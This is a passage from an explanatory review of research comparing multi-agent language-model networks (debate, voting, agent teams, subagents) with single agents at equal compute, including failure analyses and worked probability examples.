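With only 100 tokens, the models hardly reasoned at all, and some networks were ahead. With 500 tokens or more, the single agent had the highest average, but its lead over debate shrank to less than a point. "Matches" is therefore a fairer description than the title's "outperform". However, with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder questions, debate beat the standard single agent by three to five points at every budget from 500 tokens up.

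The budgets were only upper limits. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had a budget of 1,000 tokens, the single agent wrote fewer than 300 tokens of visible reasoning on average, while the sequential network wrote about 500. So the single agent did at least as well as the network while apparently doing less work.

The two systems also made different mistakes. Of 1,175 hard questions, the single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent answered 389 correctly and the sequential network 337, but at least one of them was right on 461. A router that always picked the better system for each question would have scored 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent. The network tended to do better on questions that required considering many possibilities, and worse when it strayed from the question.

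Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with an argument much like the proof that one machine can copy any network. A message can't contain more information about the answer than the material its sender drew on. This argument assumes that the single agent uses all its material well, so they tested what happens when it can't. When they replaced 30% of the text in Qwen3's context with random words, the single agent was still ahead. When they replaced 70%, the sequential network was clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences instead did not put the network ahead. A network may therefore help when a single model can no longer tell good information from bad, rather than whenever it has a lot to read.

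### Communication or just more attempts

Some equal-budget comparisons test networks against simple voting, in which the same model answers a question several times without seeing its earlier answers and a program takes the most common one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies to see how networks compare with this voting. Anyone who claims that a network gains from communication must compare it with a rival that used at least as many resources. A rival that does as well with no more resources is enough to rule out a gain.

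Across 474 comparisons in which the single system could answer several times or had the same budget as the network, the network scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average and was not ahead in 74% of cases. Of 123 apparent gains by networks over a single attempt, 53 disappeared when the single system could answer several times.

One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, shows how this can happen. On average, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote among the answers those agents gave before debating 74.7%. Debate seemed to help when compared with a single attempt, but it used more computation than the vote and was right less often.

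These averages don't show how often networks help in general. Six of the nine studies were sceptical checks of claims about networks, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi warns that the studies are not a random sample. The comparisons that matched a particular resource showed a much smaller average deficit of 1.2 points.

It is also arguable whether five separate attempts and a vote make a single system. They could be described as a network of five copies that never communicate, in which case the simpler network beat the more elaborate one. These comparisons test whether the members gain anything by reading each other's work.

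Debate and a mixture of agents scored slightly higher than voting in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), where Wunderlich and colleagues compared the best scores of several systems that used up to about 20 times the computation of a single attempt. Voting reached 68.7%, debate 70.0%, and a mixture of agents 71.4%. In a mixture of agents, several models answer, then further layers of models read those answers and improve on them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that the systems used comparable rather than exactly equal computation. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team divided into a planner, an executor and a critic tied with a single agent at 73.9%, even when the team had two to three times as much computation.

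### When debate makes answers worse

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also offers a simple model of why debate can hurt. Suppose that in each round a member with the wrong answer switches to the right one with probability $a$, and a member with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability $b$. If a share $p$ of the members is right at the start of a round, the expected change is

$$\Delta p = (1-p)\,a - p\,b.$$

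Let $p$ be the share of members with the right answer, $a$ the chance that a wrong member switches to it in a round of debate, and $b$ the chance that a right member abandons it. The share rises if $p$ is below $a/(a+b)$ and falls if it is above. With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, the dividing line is 75%. A group that starts at 60% rises to 66% after one round, while one that starts at 90% falls to 84%. Debate that helps on hard questions can therefore hurt on easy ones. The model assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay fixed however many members already agree, which is unlikely, but it shows that members who are usually right must be very reluctant to abandon right answers for debate to help them.

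In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies debate 250 difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds. They got 56.7% right and used about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote among 16 separate answers got 58.1% right with about 14,000 tokens. The difference in accuracy is well within the margin of error. But the debaters agreed unanimously on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers. Someone who treated unanimous agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore have accepted more wrong answers from the debate.

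### Whether members combine what they know

Copies that vote on the same question have little information to exchange, because they have all received the same text. Communication should matter more when each member has different information, as in the game with two bits. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore built a task with four candidates and gave each of five agents only part of the evidence. All five received facts that favoured a wrong candidate. Each also received two of six further facts, and the six together pointed to the right candidate.

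| | Correct |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% |
| Choosing at random | 25.0% |
| Debate with messages about unrelated questions | 24.8% |
| Debate with real messages | 18.2% |
| Vote among 30 separate answers, each from partial evidence | 1.0% |

Real debate did far better than voting that used about the same number of tokens, so in a narrow sense communication helped. But it did worse than guessing, and no better than a debate in which the messages were about something else. In just 6% of cases, every agent mentioned all the facts that it alone needed to pass on. Together the agents had the information needed for the right answer, but they mostly repeated what they all knew and agreed on the wrong candidate.

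Llama 3.1 8B is old and weak, and a stronger model might share its evidence more thoroughly. But DeepSeek-R1 14B, a larger reasoning model, did no better in a smaller trial of 50 cases. It got every case right when it had all the evidence and none right when the evidence was split.

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), Christoph Riedl, who also worked on the pooled analysis of human groups, proposed a test for genuine coordination. The test is whether the members' behaviour taken together predicts what the group does next better than their behaviour taken separately. Riedl's groups played a guessing game in which the agents could not talk to each other and got only minimal feedback about the group's result. Groups without special instructions showed some joint structure over time but little useful alignment. Giving each agent a different personality made their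 roles more distinct. When Riedl also told the agents to think about what the others might do, their contributions began to complement each other.

The result suggests that the wording of a prompt can determine whether a set of agents behaves like a team. But a well-coordinated group can still do badly, and Riedl's test doesn't show whether a single agent would have done better. Adding the test to a comparison of scores could be useful, since it might show whether a network won by coordinating or only by making more attempts.

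### How networks fail

According to a summary in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), Cemri and colleagues' *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) examined seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks and found that the gains over single agents were often minimal. It identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. In one breakdown, about 42% of failures came from how people had specified or designed the system, for example with unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. Another 37% came from misalignment between agents, such as conflicting assumptions or information that never reached the agent that needed it. The rest came from poor checking or from stopping too soon.

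The people who labelled the failures agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that the resulting dataset contains more than 1,600 labelled runs. Cemri and colleagues found that simple changes to prompts were not enough to fix the largest group of failures.

Anthropic's engineers ran into several of these problems. Early versions of their system started 50 subagents for simple questions. In one case, the lead agent gave a vague instruction about a semiconductor shortage. One subagent then investigated the car industry in 2021, while two others duplicated each other's research on current supply chains. The engineers reduced these problems by having the lead agent give each subagent an objective, a format and clear boundaries.

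In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 failed runs in areas including medicine, programming and finance. Most problems involved failing to recover from an error or reaching a bad consensus. Many first appeared after the agents saw each other's answers, and groups sometimes suppressed a correct minority. This fits the debate experiment, in which members abandoned right answers. Because the study included only failed runs, its figures can't show how often networks fail or whether single agents would have avoided the same mistakes.

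Larger networks also have more to coordinate. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when agents built an application together, each used the fewest tokens in a network of about eight. Use per agent rose beyond that size, while total use rose throughout as the network grew. Kim and colleagues tested networks of up to nine agents and found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

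### Tasks with answers that a program can check

The strongest budget-controlled result in favour of teams comes from tasks where a program can score every attempt. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter model a budget of 100 agents. They compared 100 separate agents, one large team and ten teams of ten, keeping the best result from each arrangement. The 12 tasks included writing fast programs for graphics chips, proving theorems formally and developing software exploits. Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and beat the single large team on all four tasks where they tested one.

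The explanation is statistical. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and that separate agents average 50, teams of ten average 62 and a team of 100 averages 70. (These figures are invented.)

| | Average score | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 separate agents | 50 | about 75 |
| Ten teams of ten | 62 | about 77 |
| One team of 100 | 70 | 70 |

The large team has the highest average but only one chance to get lucky. Separate agents have many chances but a low average, and small teams fall between them on both.

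At equal dollar cost, the same small teams, which used a fairly small model, beat a frontier model on half the tasks but had no such advantage on the other half. The method also needs a reliable way to score attempts. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), which tested ten leading models on a broader set of tasks, found that repeated attempts helped less than they should have because the models often failed to pick out their own correct answers. The gains Wang and colleagues found may therefore not extend to tasks such as giving advice, where no program can identify the best answer.

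A single agent can also use a large budget either to continue one session or to start several new ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares these options using Elo, the chess rating system, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The best of ten separate sessions beats a single session with odds of 10 to 1, so each tenfold increase in separate sessions adds exactly 400 points. At first, continuing one session usually gained more than that, but later it gained less, and starting new sessions became the better choice. In a fair test against a network, a single agent should be able to do both.

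*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) describes the most extreme case of checking small pieces of work. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. A language model that gets each move right 99% of the time makes its first mistake after about 100 moves on average. Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to small agents that voted until one answer led by a set number of votes, and the system completed the puzzle without an error.

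If each vote is right with probability $p$, the votes are independent and there are only two possible answers, the probability that the wrong one gets $k$ votes ahead first is

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{k}}.$$

With $p = 0.99$ and a required lead of three votes, the chance of getting a step wrong is about one in a million, and the chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error is about 34%. With a lead of four, the chance of finishing without an error rises to about 99%. A few more votes therefore make the system much more reliable, provided that the agents don't all make the same mistake.

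This is impressive evidence that unreliable members can form a reliable network, but it is weak evidence of general intelligence. The puzzle divides into tiny steps in an obvious way, Meyerson and colleagues supplied the rule for choosing moves, and an ordinary program of a few lines solves it perfectly. Most long projects don't come with the steps listed, and working them out is a large part of the job.

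### Dividing only the work that divides

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, tried to identify in advance which work a network should divide. They drew each task as a graph in which each step is linked to the steps it depends on. A link is a bridge if removing it splits the graph in two. For example, if a report needs a market analysis and a legal analysis, and only the final summary uses both, the link from each analysis to the summary is a bridge. Subagents tended to help where a few bridges joined otherwise separate parts, while a single agent was often better where the steps were tightly connected. Adding more agents or layers of delegation didn't reliably help.

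A system that followed this rule would sometimes behave like a network and sometimes like a single agent. It could get the gain in finance without the loss in Minecraft if it recognised which kind of task it faced before starting. Such a system would more plausibly earn a high universal intelligence score than a network that always divides its work. The evidence so far comes from only a few long benchmarks, where the advantage depends on predicting the bridges correctly.

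### How quickly comparisons go out of date

In mathematics, a comparison between a network and a single system can lose its value within months. In May 2026, Google's AI co-mathematician scored 48% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not directly comparable, because Epoch had published a corrected set of 43 problems in between. Even so, comparing a network from the spring with a model from the autumn would mostly measure a few months of progress in models.

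The same applies to most of the experiments with networks, whose models are now a year or more old. Better models could change the results in either direction, because they leave less for a network to add on tasks they can do alone but may also be better at delegating and sharing information. Tran and Kiela tested this on several versions of Gemini, with no limit on thinking. From Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, each stronger version improved both the single agent and the sequential network, and the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead. However, they tested only questions with short answers, and projects that run for days may give a network more to do.
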